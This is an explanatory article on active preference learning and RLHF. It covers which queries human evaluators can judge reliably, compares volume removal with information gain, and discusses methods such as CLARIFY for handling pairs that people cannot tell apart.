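# Informative Questions and What Human Evaluators Can Judge

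## Why useful questions can be hard to answer

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge a system's behavior and the system uses those judgments to learn what they want. Developers use these methods when people can recognize good behavior but can't write a rule for it, as with a helpful reply or a robot's backflip. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so researchers look for the questions whose answers would teach the system most. Those questions tend to concern strange, borderline or complicated behavior, which people often judge badly. A developer can restrict the questions to clear and natural-looking cases, but may then never ask about the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

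### The digit experiment

In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported trying to teach a program to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as a 5 and a 7. Most programs of this kind learn from many labeled examples. Theirs started with one image of each digit, generated new images in between, and relied on people to show where one digit ended and the other began.

The method came from earlier work on small neural networks, which Baum and Lang had tested in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* with a computer supplying the answers. An image of n pixels is a point in a space of n dimensions. In the simplest case, a classifier is a flat surface through that space with the 5s on one side and the 7s on the other, so a straight line from a known 5 to a known 7 must cross it somewhere. To find the crossing, the algorithm asks whether the line's midpoint is a 5 or a 7. If it is a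 5, the crossing lies in the half nearer the 7; otherwise it lies in the other half. Each answer halves the stretch left to search, so ten answers locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. With n points on the surface, the algorithm can solve n equations for the n numbers that define the surface.

A person's label for an image halfway between the digits is useful because the program can't already predict it, as it can for a crisp 5. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta considers the easiest case, a single cut-off point on a line with no errors in the labels. A program learning from random examples would need a million labels where one that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs about 20. Baum and Lang also saw large gains on two artificial problems, where their method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while standard training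 fit only 90% of its training examples after 150 hours.

Lang and Baum then replaced the computer with people. The midpoint between a 5 and a 7 is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two, a grey overlay of both. Lang and Baum expected mistakes if they flashed such images on a screen one at a time and had people type in labels, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability", as Bary recounts in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (2015). The resulting classifier did worse than three standard methods that learned from additional real examples. It also did worse than a baseline that used no further human answers and put the boundary midway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It did better only than a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint.

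*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) describes a query about such a blend as wasted. The comparison with the baseline suggests that the answers did harm, since the program would have done better to ignore them. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), who went on to build a theory of learning from unreliable answers, report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the method failed because people gave conflicting answers about the blurs, as they generally do when psychologists ask them to locate the exact edge of a concept. The method is also very sensitive to small errors. In its original form, the later points lie close to the first one, so a slight error in any of them tilts the fitted surface a long way.

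Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this experiment. Many took it as a reason to stop letting programs invent questions for people, and *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) presents drawing questions from real data as a response to the problem. Bary objects that scrolling to the border between two digits is an unnatural task, and that other kinds of question would suit people better. That seems fair, since Lang and Baum tested one kind of question with one interface. However, they had dropped the more ordinary version, which showed one blend at a time, because they expected errors. Settles also describes invented questions that worked very well in a laboratory, where a robot designed and ran its own experiments on yeast and cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments. Yeast either grows or doesn't, however odd the mixture, so the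 trouble with the digit questions was that they didn't suit the people answering them.

### From digits to behavior

A digit usually has a correct label, but people judging behavior can often say only which of two examples they prefer. Reward learning starts from such preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Their system produces trajectories (sequences of states and actions), which software cuts into clips one or two seconds long. In each query, a person compares two clips and says which is better. The researchers use the answers to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good people would find a piece of behavior. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the system to score highly on the reward model, and the cycle repeats with clips of the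 new behavior.

This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. With language models, people compare two replies to the same prompt instead of two clips. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the standard for aligning such models.

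To turn comparisons into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on quality. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two clips. Suppose that a clip of a robot setting a cup down gently has a reward of 3, and a clip of the robot letting the cup drop the last few centimeters has a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88: asked a hundred times, people would choose the gentle clip about 88 times. Equal rewards would give 0.5, a coin toss. Training runs the formula in reverse, adjusting the rewards until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. If someone picks the dropped cup, the penalty on the current scores is −ln 0.12, roughly 2.1, against 0.13 for the expected choice. Surprising answers therefore move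 the scores most.

People may also give surprising answers by mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.88 in the example to 0.84. These errors favor neither clip and average out over many queries. But neither the formula nor the correction accounts for whether the person can see what matters. Two clips that differ greatly in reward count as an easy comparison even if what makes one of them bad happens behind the robot's arm.

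### Choosing what to ask

In active learning, the learner chooses its questions, as the digit program did. The gains can be large with real or simulated data too. In a small demonstration by Settles, a classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 labels near the boundary where it was uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule, training several reward models and sending people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

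Researchers still disagree about which comparisons to favor. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, pairs of replies with almost the same reward, because they are the most ambiguous. Melikidze and colleagues favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and their pipeline matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. The aims differ somewhat, since the large-gap pairs are meant to give a good signal for fine-tuning a language model, while the near-ties are meant to make a reward model more precise. The choice formula also suggests why near-ties can be a problem. If a pair looks like a tie because the learner does not yet know which reply people prefer, an answer is useful, but if it looks like a tie because people are torn, the answer is close to random.

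Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give an example from driving. A self-driving car has to find out how fast its passenger wants it to merge, and its software treats every speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour as equally likely. Asking whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 splits this range in half. A perfectly accurate answer would give one bit of information, the most that a comparison of two options can yield. But a human passenger can't tell the two speeds apart, so the question is useless.

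How informative a question is also depends on who answers it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, treats choosing the comparison and choosing the annotator as one problem, because annotators differ in reliability and a question that is very informative when an expert answers it may be much less so when someone else does.

### Informative, evaluable, realistic, legible

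In practice, a query can have some of the following four properties without the others, though they are easy to confuse. A query is informative if its answer would, on average, greatly reduce the learner's uncertainty about what the person wants. It is evaluable if a given person, with given time and tools, can judge it correctly. It is realistic if the behavior it shows could occur in the environment where the system will work. That behavior is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently tell what goal the system is pursuing, an idea that roboticists have defined formally. Informativeness depends on what the learner already knows, and evaluability depends on who is judging, so both can change even when the clip stays the same.

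The merging question is realistic, and it would be informative if the passenger could answer it, but it is not evaluable. The digit blends were neither realistic nor evaluable, but their unnatural appearance may not be the only reason people failed on them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make digits that resemble real handwriting but that neural networks are undecided about or that two networks classify differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on nearly 20,000 of these images, and people's answers varied substantially on more than half of the images. The researchers were trying to divide people, so this figure does not measure how often people disagree about ordinary handwriting, but it shows that an image can look natural and still be hard to agree on. The disagreement was also predictable.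 After one network was trained further on people's answers, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and theirs rose from 0.08 to 0.74. A developer could use such predictions to find hard cases or to discard them.

Many questions are easy to judge but give a reward model no new information. After a few hundred comparisons, the model already predicts with confidence that people prefer a glass on the table to a broken one on the floor. Other easy questions show things that cannot happen, such as a simulated arm passing through a solid shelf. Anyone can reject that clip at once, but the answer doesn't help train a real robot, because its arm could never do that.

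Legibility is harder to separate from evaluability, because both involve understanding what one sees. A pharmacy robot might swing its arm in a wide arc toward the left of two bottles. Its goal is obvious to everyone in the room, but only someone who knows the prescription can say whether it chose the correct bottle. A warehouse robot might move boxes in an order nobody can follow until every box is on its proper shelf. An observer could not have guessed the goal halfway through, but can still check the result against a list.

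### What a filter may remove

If people answer some questions badly, the obvious remedy is to leave those questions out. Christiano and colleagues did this in a mild form by letting people mark two clips as impossible to compare and excluding those pairs from the training data. Stricter filters screen queries before anyone sees them, allowing only behavior that looks natural or comparisons that people will probably find easy.

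Whether this does harm depends on why people cannot answer. The passenger who cannot tell 24.9 from 25.1 miles per hour loses nothing at either speed. Angluin and colleagues use a similar idea in one of their definitions of success, under which it does not matter how the finished program classifies a blur if a person cannot be sure whether it is a 5 or a 7. That rule is sensible for digits but bad for a long piece of software with a security hole that the reviewer has no time to find. The reviewer's question has a right answer and a wrong one that does harm, but the data do not distinguish the reviewer's "cannot compare" from the passenger's.

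A learner can overlook cases even without a filter that limits its questions to those people can judge. Dasgupta describes data in four groups along a line, with two large groups at the ends and two small ones between them. A learner that starts with examples from the large groups asks all its later questions in one small group and none in the other, and ends up with an error rate of 5% when 2.5% was possible. One remedy is to keep every classifier that fits the answers so far and ask about cases where those classifiers disagree. The filter can block this remedy, because the learner may correctly identify where it is uncertain and still be unable to ask anyone about it.

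The main concern with filtering out questions that evaluators can't judge well is that the filter may disproportionately remove the cases where errors do the most harm. This happens when behaviors that are harder to judge are also more harmful to misjudge, and collecting more answers to the questions that pass the filter will not recover the missing cases. If difficulty is unrelated to harm, the filter makes learning slower or less complete across all cases.

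## Calculating how much an answer will teach

A developer can avoid some unanswerable questions without filtering them out beforehand, by having the learner estimate how reliable each answer will be and include that estimate when it calculates the question's value. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for doing this with robots that learn from comparisons. The method leads a robot toward questions that people find easy, but it accounts for only one kind of difficulty.

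The robot in their work scores a trajectory by weighting a few features, such as its speed or its distance from an obstacle. It knows the features but not the weights, which differ from person to person, so it keeps many candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. After every answer, it raises the probability of the candidates that made the answer likely and lowers the rest. Planning the best series of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot chooses one question at a time, picking the one with the highest score. What it learns therefore depends heavily on how it scores questions.

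### Volume removal

A popular score at the time was volume removal. When a person answers, the robot multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. The results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 again, but the score leaves out this step. A question's score is the shortfall the robot expects from asking it.

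For two clips, let p be the chance that the person picks the first one, averaged over all the candidates. If the person does pick it, the total falls from 1 to p, which removes 1 − p. If the person picks the other clip, the answer removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

and this is largest when p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Now suppose that both clips are the same. Their rewards are equal whatever the weights, so the choice formula gives 1/2 for every candidate and p is 1/2. Two identical clips therefore reach the maximum, and no other question can score higher. The answer does remove half the volume, but it removes half from every candidate, and rescaling brings back exactly the beliefs the robot had before.

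Robots that used volume removal had nevertheless learned from people's answers. Bıyık and colleagues say this is because the robots' search usually stopped at a question that scored higher than similar questions, but not the highest overall. Such a question can be more informative than the useless one that scores highest.

Almost identical clips cause a similar problem, and volume removal can lead to questions like the one about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for the plates on a kitchen table, and treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely. It could ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Asking about 3.5 or 6.5 would split the range at the same point and be far easier to answer, but volume removal gives both questions the same score.

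### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues proposed using information gain instead, which is the amount by which the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For an answer with two possible values, of probability p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The robot could calculate its uncertainty about the weights before and after each possible answer, but there is an equivalent and simpler form:

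information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer given the person's reward)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's reward function. For each candidate set of weights, the robot calculates how unpredictable the answers of a person with those weights would be, then averages the results. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing what the person wants, which is the part an answer can reduce.

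If a person would have to toss a coin whatever their weights, the second term is 1 bit and cancels the first completely. The second term is close to 0 when a person could answer confidently whatever their weights, so nearly all of the first remains. The score is therefore highest when the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily, without a separate bonus for easy questions. Identical clips, the best question under volume removal, score 0, the lowest possible.

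Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) had already used the same subtraction in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, and they trace the general approach to the 1950s. They describe it as looking for questions on which the candidates make different predictions, each with high confidence. They warn that a learner that uses only the first term may keep asking the questions with the noisiest answers. *SynAct* (2026) gives a recent example with agents built on language models. Expert help at the decisions that revealed most about whether the task would succeed improved the agents' results by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for help at randomly chosen decisions. Help at the decisions where the agents' actions varied most improved results by only 6.8 points, because much of the variation was cosmetic.

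### Four questions in bits

Suppose the household robot has narrowed its owner's preferred speed to either 2 or 8 meters per second, which it considers equally likely. Suppose also that the owner loses one unit of reward for each meter per second the robot is off. If the robot asks the owner to compare clips at 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second, the rewards differ by 0.2, and the choice formula gives a 55% chance that the owner picks the better clip. If it asks about 3.5 and 6.5, the rewards differ by 3 and the chance is 95%.

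The robot could also show two long recordings in which it clears the whole table at varying speeds. An owner who followed both would be certain which was better, so a fully reliable answer would be worth 1 bit. But this owner loses track 60% of the time and then guesses. They pick the better recording in the 40% of cases where they follow both and in half of the other 60%, or 70% of the time overall.

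| Question | Chance of picking the better clip | H(answer) | Expected H(answer given reward) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical clips | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 55% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 3.5 or 6.5 m/s | 95% | 1 | 0.286 | 0.71 |
| Two long recordings | 70% | 1 | 0.881 | 0.12 |

Volume removal gives all four questions the same score of 1/2. But one answer about 3.5 and 6.5 would give the robot as many bits of information as about a hundred answers to the near-tie question.

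The owner understands the recordings 40% of the time, but the answer is worth only 12% of what it would be if they always understood, because the robot can't tell informed answers from guesses. If the owner said "I couldn't follow that" instead of guessing, the robot would receive a fully reliable answer 40% of the time and the question would be worth 0.4 bits, more than three times as much. This only works if people notice when they haven't understood.

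### Simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car sharing a highway with another vehicle, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and the arm of a Fetch robot reaching past an obstacle. For each task they generated 100 random sets of weights, had a simulated person with those weights answer the robot's questions, and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. It also received fewer wrong answers, particularly to its early questions. Information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its advantage over volume removal in wrong answers came largely from how hard the volume-removal questions were.

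The simulated people chose according to the same formula that the robot used to predict their choices, so the robot's estimates of difficulty were correct by design. Real people are a better test. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. In each experiment, a participant saw 30 comparisons in mixed order, half from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each comparison, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the clips apart.

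Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in driving and tossing, though not with the Fetch robot. At the end of the driving and tossing experiments, they watched two trajectories, each optimized for the reward learned with one of the methods, and preferred the one based on information gain. This preference is stronger evidence than the ratings, because people can answer a question wrongly even if they find it easy, but a robot that has learned the wrong weights is unlikely to behave as its user wants.

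The study was small, though, and its clips were short and differed in only a few features. The researchers also described these features in plain language and asked participants to rank them before the first question. That was a sensible way to help people answer consistently, but it meant participants already knew what to look for. The experiments therefore show that information gain avoids near ties, but they show little about clips that people have trouble understanding.

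Later work has mostly accepted the comparison with volume removal. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) adopted information gain because of that comparison in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. Information gain was still the standard baseline when Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a new method against it in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a robot needed 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, but only 563 questions chosen by information gain. It needed 413 with a third method, which looked for questions near the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other.

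### "About Equal" and the cost of asking

People in the user studies had to pick a clip even when they saw no difference. In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues also tried a third answer, "About Equal". They added a number δ to the choice formula for the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

The formula for the chance of preferring B is the same with A and B swapped, and the chance of "About Equal" is the remaining probability. Most of the experiments used δ = 1. With that value, the household robot's owner would answer "About Equal" roughly 46% of the time when asked about 4.9 and 5.1, and roughly 10% of the time when asked about 3.5 and 6.5.

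The extra option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning with both methods. Identical clips were also no longer the best question under volume removal, because the three answers to such a question are not equally likely. Part of the benefit came from the "About Equal" answers themselves, which indicate that the two rewards are close. When the researchers discarded these answers, the robot learned more slowly on three of the four tasks.

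Someone confused by two long recordings may well choose "About Equal" if it is the only way to avoid picking one, and the robot will then treat their confusion as evidence that the recordings are equally good. The simulated users never chose this option out of confusion, and the real participants did not have it.

Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer give each question a penalty, which the robot subtracts from the information gain. The robot stops asking when the best remaining question has a negative net value. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the household robot would ask about 3.5 and 6.5, would find the long recordings barely worth asking about, and would never ask about 4.9 and 5.1. In one set of simulations, the penalty was smaller when the clips differed mainly in a single feature, which should make them easier to interpret. The researchers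 set the overall size of the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 others. In those tests, the robot stopped close to the best point.

The proof that this is the right time to stop relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a later answer adds no more to what the robot already knows than it would have added on its own. That holds on average for a list of questions fixed in advance. But the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answers, and an answer can make a later question more useful than it first appeared. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this in a related context in their 2020 journal article. The 2019 paper had claimed that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible series, but the article states that information gain does not guarantee this. The article keeps the stopping rule, which is probably a good rule of thumb.

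A penalty could also make a robot less likely to show confusing clips, but it only affects which questions the robot asks. If the robot does ask a confusing question, it will give the answer as much weight as it would have without the penalty.

### What the choice formula counts as easy

To predict which questions people can answer, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues name the accuracy of this model as the main limitation of their approach. In the standard formula, how people choose between two options depends only on the gap between their rewards, an assumption economists call Simple Scalability. But Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that two health insurance plans can be hard to compare even when one is much better, because they differ in cost, coverage and choice of doctors all at once.

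Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested this with phone plans. Participants chose a plan for a customer whose data use they knew, so one plan was always cheapest and the researchers knew by how much. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a comparison gets harder as the advantages and disadvantages that a person has to weigh against each other grow. For example, suppose two options have three equally important features, worth 10, 7 and 9 in the first option and 3, 15 and 5 in the second. The first option has the higher total, 26 to 23, but it is better by 7 and 4 on two features and worse by 8 on the other. If the first option's features were instead worth 3, 14 and 9, the totals would be the same, but the features would differ by only 0, 1 and 4. The choice formula gives a 95% chance of a correct answer in both cases.

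In the experiment, comparisons were much easier when one plan was better in nearly every respect. Participants who saw such a problem twice changed their answer about 5% of the time. When the tradeoffs were greatest, they changed it more than four times as often and made more errors. Both patterns remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in value.

Si suggests that some findings of this kind may reflect differences in taste between people. In an experiment with snacks, 84% of choices favored KitKat over M&M's and 58% favored M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% favored KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Under the standard formula, the last figure should be the largest. These results could arise because people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare, or because some people always choose chocolate and others always choose fruit. In the two experiments that Si reanalyzed, differences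 in taste were enough to explain the data. When a reward model is trained on the pooled answers of many people, a 60/40 split may likewise reflect either hesitation or disagreement. Si's explanation does not undermine the phone-plan result, because Shubatt and Yang compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones and knew which plan was correct.

Unlike a phone plan, a video clip may hide some of the features being compared. Suppose the household robot shows one clip in which it clears the table quickly but cracks a plate behind a stack of bowls, and another in which it works slowly and breaks nothing. The robot has detected the crack but hasn't learned whether its owner cares more about speed or about plates. If the clips' rewards differ by 3 whichever the owner cares about more, the robot will rate this as an easy question worth 0.71 bits, like the one about 3.5 and 6.5. But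 an owner who can't see the crack will choose the fast clip in both cases, and this systematic error will lead the robot to conclude that cracked plates very probably don't matter.

Even errors that favor neither clip can leave the robot worse off than before. Imagine that it takes the two long recordings for an ordinary 95/5 question, when the owner really picks the better one only 70% of the time. After the answer, the robot is 95% sure of a conclusion that is wrong 30% of the time. One can measure the effect by the logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to the truth. Before the question this is log₂ 0.5, or −1. Afterward it is, on average,

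0.7 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ −1.35

The robot's expected gain was 0.71 bits, but it lost 0.35 bits. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the general problem that, when the model of the answers is wrong, information gain can favor experiments that only appear informative. Searching for good questions makes this worse. In the 2019 simulations, the robot chose from 500,000 candidate questions, and picking the highest score from that many tends to select questions whose scores are too high.

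One possible remedy is to fit the model to each person. An appendix to *Asking Easy Questions* shows how the robot could learn a user's δ and how noisy their choices are. In simulations with biased users, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that fitting the noise level was useful but could not always capture the bias. The choice of model matters a good deal. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the standard formula did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. A single noise level also can't help with the cracked plate, because it changes how much weight the robot gives to every answer from that person, and the problem there is one misleading clip.

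For clips that lead people to guess, the robot can correct its calculation by including u, the chance that the person understands the question. The chance of each answer is then u times the value from the choice formula plus (1 − u)/2. With u = 0.4, the robot would correctly value the long recordings at 0.12 bits and ask about 3.5 and 6.5 instead. Information gain is still calculated by the same subtraction. The difficult part is estimating u, which has to be done from evidence about the evaluator and the clip rather than from the rewards.

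### Bits and consequences

A correct estimate of u would also rank confusing questions last, whatever they were about. Information gain measures how much the robot learns about the weights, not how much that knowledge matters. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that many different weights can lead to the same behavior, so a robot may spend questions on distinctions that make no difference. Their method lets the designer specify which differences count, for example those that change how the robot ranks trajectories. It did up to 85% better than information gain when the learned rewards had to carry over to a new setting. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* instead requires the learner to rank every pair correctly, so the learner keeps asking about a pair until it is confident which option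 is better, however small the difference.

Neither approach necessarily accounts for rare but dangerous cases. Ellis and colleagues argue that a weight affecting only a few trajectories is less important because it will not change most comparisons. That is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally bad, but a weight that matters only when a child walks into the kitchen also affects few trajectories, and a mistake there could be much worse than most.

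A designer can instead measure how much an answer reduces the expected loss from a mistake. Suppose the robot has to choose between two equally likely hypotheses and loses L if it chooses wrongly. A 95% reliable answer lowers its chance of a mistake from 50% to 5%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.45L. A 70% reliable answer lowers the chance to 30%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.2L. If the clear question is about reaching speed (L = 1) and the confusing one is about carrying knives past a child (L = 100), the reductions are 0.45 and 20. The confusing question provides a sixth as much information but reduces the expected loss by about 44 times as much.

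*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses this kind of calculation to decide when a robot should interrupt a person. The robot estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer and asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, it performed better and asked fewer questions than a robot that asked whenever it was uncertain. But it predicts people's answers using the same kind of choice formula with one fixed noise level, so it can recognize that a question about knives is important and still overestimate its chance of getting a correct answer.

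## Avoiding comparisons people cannot tell apart

An evaluator who can't tell two clips apart may decline to answer. The learner can then drop the question, give less weight to answers on similar pairs, or stop asking about such pairs. How much this hurts learning depends on why the evaluator declined.

### Answers that fail near a boundary

After Lang and Baum's experiment with blended digits, theorists studied what a program can learn if people's answers are unreliable only near the boundary between two categories. *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997) allows wrong or "don't care" answers to any question near the boundary, and assumes that the program will never meet cases from that region in use. Under these assumptions, a program can still learn a category enclosed by two flat surfaces. Baum already had an algorithm for surfaces that pass through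 the origin, and Blum and colleagues extended it to surfaces in any position.

For handwritten digits, it is reasonable to assume that future cases will not include images people cannot judge reliably, such as a grey overlay of a 5 and a 7, because people do not write digits that way. The assumption is less safe for a robot, because training changes the robot's behavior and may lead it to act in ways that people cannot judge reliably.

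In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) consider a labeler who can decline to answer or answer wrongly. In the simplest case, the program has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weakest assumption is that the labeler declines at least as often close to the cut-off as farther away, and that any answers given are right at least half the time at every point. Any estimate the program stops with is then probably accurate, but the program may never gather enough evidence to stop. To limit the number of questions, Yan and colleagues also assume that the labeler declines and errs less as the distance from the cut-off grows.

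Declining can have a much larger advantage over guessing here than it did with the household robot's long recordings. Suppose the program has to locate the cut-off to within 0.01, and one labeler declines 99% of the time at that distance but never makes a mistake. The program needs about 100 questions to get one answer, and that answer is correct. Another labeler always answers but guesses at random 99% of the time, and so is right 50.5% of the time. The program needs on the order of 10,000 answers to distinguish that from pure chance. In general, if the program needs n questions with a labeler who declines, it needs roughly n² with one who guesses.

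Refusals can even help the algorithm find the cut-off. The algorithm repeatedly asks about three evenly spaced points in the remaining range. If the labeler declines clearly more often at the middle point than at the lower one, the algorithm infers that the cut-off is nearer the middle and discards the lowest quarter of the range. When refusals rise steeply enough toward the cut-off, the algorithm could ignore the labels and still need close to the smallest possible number of questions. But if the labeler declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, refusals don't help locate the cut-off within that range.

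This all assumes that people decline because a case is close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is at 0.1 but cases around 0.5 are complicated, the labeler may decline them more often than cases around 0.25. The algorithm may then discard everything below 0.25, including the cut-off, and it never returns to a discarded range. The assumption about mistakes also rules out systematic error, such as the owner's answers about the hidden cracked plate, which are wrong more than half the time.

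### How CLARIFY chooses clearer pairs

There is no ready-made scale for how hard two clips of robot behavior are to tell apart. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds one from people's answers and refusals. A person compares two clips from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, each 50 time steps long (about a second and a half of video), and can skip a pair that is too similar to judge. The reward model learns only from the answered pairs, but the method uses the skipped ones to predict which other pairs people would skip.

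The process starts with a batch of randomly chosen pairs. A neural network called an encoder turns each clip into 16 numbers, which serve as coordinates, so that any two clips are some distance apart. Part of the encoder's training consists of minimizing an ambiguity loss:

average distance within skipped pairs − average distance within answered pairs

The ambiguity loss draws together the clips people couldn't tell apart and separates the clips they could. On its own, it can overfit to a small set of answers or collapse many clips onto one point, because it doesn't account for which clip the person preferred. Mu and colleagues therefore add a quadrilateral loss, which takes two answered pairs at a time and favors placing the two winners close together, the two losers close together, and each winner far from the other pair's loser. A thousand answers give nearly 500,000 combinations of two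 pairs, which makes overfitting less likely. Good clips end up in one region and bad clips in another, with a gradual transition between them.

To choose new questions, the method measures the distance between the clips in each candidate pair and checks how often people answered earlier pairs at that distance. It weights each pair by the average of two scores, one based on the difference between the answer rate and the skip rate and the other on their ratio. Suppose people answered 80% of pairs at a long distance, 60% at a medium distance and 40% at a short one. The weights are about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the method is about 13 times as likely to keep a long-distance pair as a short-distance one. It then asks people about the kept pairs on which several reward models disagree most. It uses their answers to update the reward model and the encoder, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the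 question limit. Mu and colleagues then train the robot on the learned rewards.

Keeping some of the less clear pairs improved the robot's performance. When Mu and colleagues used only the pairs at the distances with the highest predicted clarity, the robot's success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% at turning a dial and from 68% to 48.6% at sweeping an object into place. They suspect that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another.

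### What skipped questions cost

Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY against five other methods on nine simulated tasks, seven with a robot arm and two with walking or running figures. A scripted teacher that knew the true rewards picked the better clip in each pair, but skipped pairs whose rewards differed by less than a set threshold. CLARIFY did best on all nine tasks when the threshold was 50% of an average clip's reward, and on eight when it was 70%.

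The most useful comparison is with OPRL, an earlier method that also selects the pairs its reward models disagree on most, but doesn't screen them for clarity first. The table gives results for three of the robot-arm tasks at the lower threshold, along with the success rate of a robot trained on the true rewards.

| Task | Questions answered, OPRL | Questions answered, CLARIFY | Success, OPRL | Success, CLARIFY | Success, true rewards |
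|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 31.7% | 76.3% | 57.3% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| Hammering a nail | 12.7% | 62.7% | 14.8% | 26.8% | 72.0% |
| Sweeping an object | 25.6% | 68.7% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 79.4% |

Reward models tend to disagree about near ties, and in the hammering task the teacher skipped about seven of every eight questions from OPRL. At that rate, 1,000 questions yield about 127 usable answers, compared with 627 for CLARIFY. However, the number of answers doesn't by itself determine how well a robot learns. With a plain reward model, the teacher answered half the questions about hammering, four times OPRL's share, but the robot almost never drove in the nail. The paper's results for this model are inconsistent, though. With 1,000 questions and the same threshold, its success rate at turning the dial is 14% in one comparison and 57% in another.

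Raising the threshold, which led to more skipping, hurt some methods far more than others. On the drawer-opening task, OPRL's success rate fell from 73% to 47%, and LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of clips, fell from 63% to 39%. CLARIFY fell only from 84% to 79%. But on the dial-turning task, OPRL did slightly better with the higher threshold. Mu and colleagues also used higher-quality recorded data for three tasks than earlier work had, so that the skips would not make every method fail.

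LiRE normally counts near ties as equal, but it had to discard them in these tests. That may have put it at a disadvantage, since Bıyık and colleagues found that their robot usually learned more slowly when they discarded "About Equal" answers. CLARIFY still used skipped pairs to train its encoder, although the answered pairs seem to have mattered more. On the sweeping task, the robot succeeded 62% of the time with the quadrilateral loss alone, 53% with the ambiguity loss alone and 68% with both.

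The tests with people were much smaller, and the researchers did the labeling themselves. In one test, they judged pairs with known differences in reward. They answered more pairs, and were right more often, as the difference grew. This supports the assumption that people skip near ties, but it does not show that every skipped pair is a near tie.

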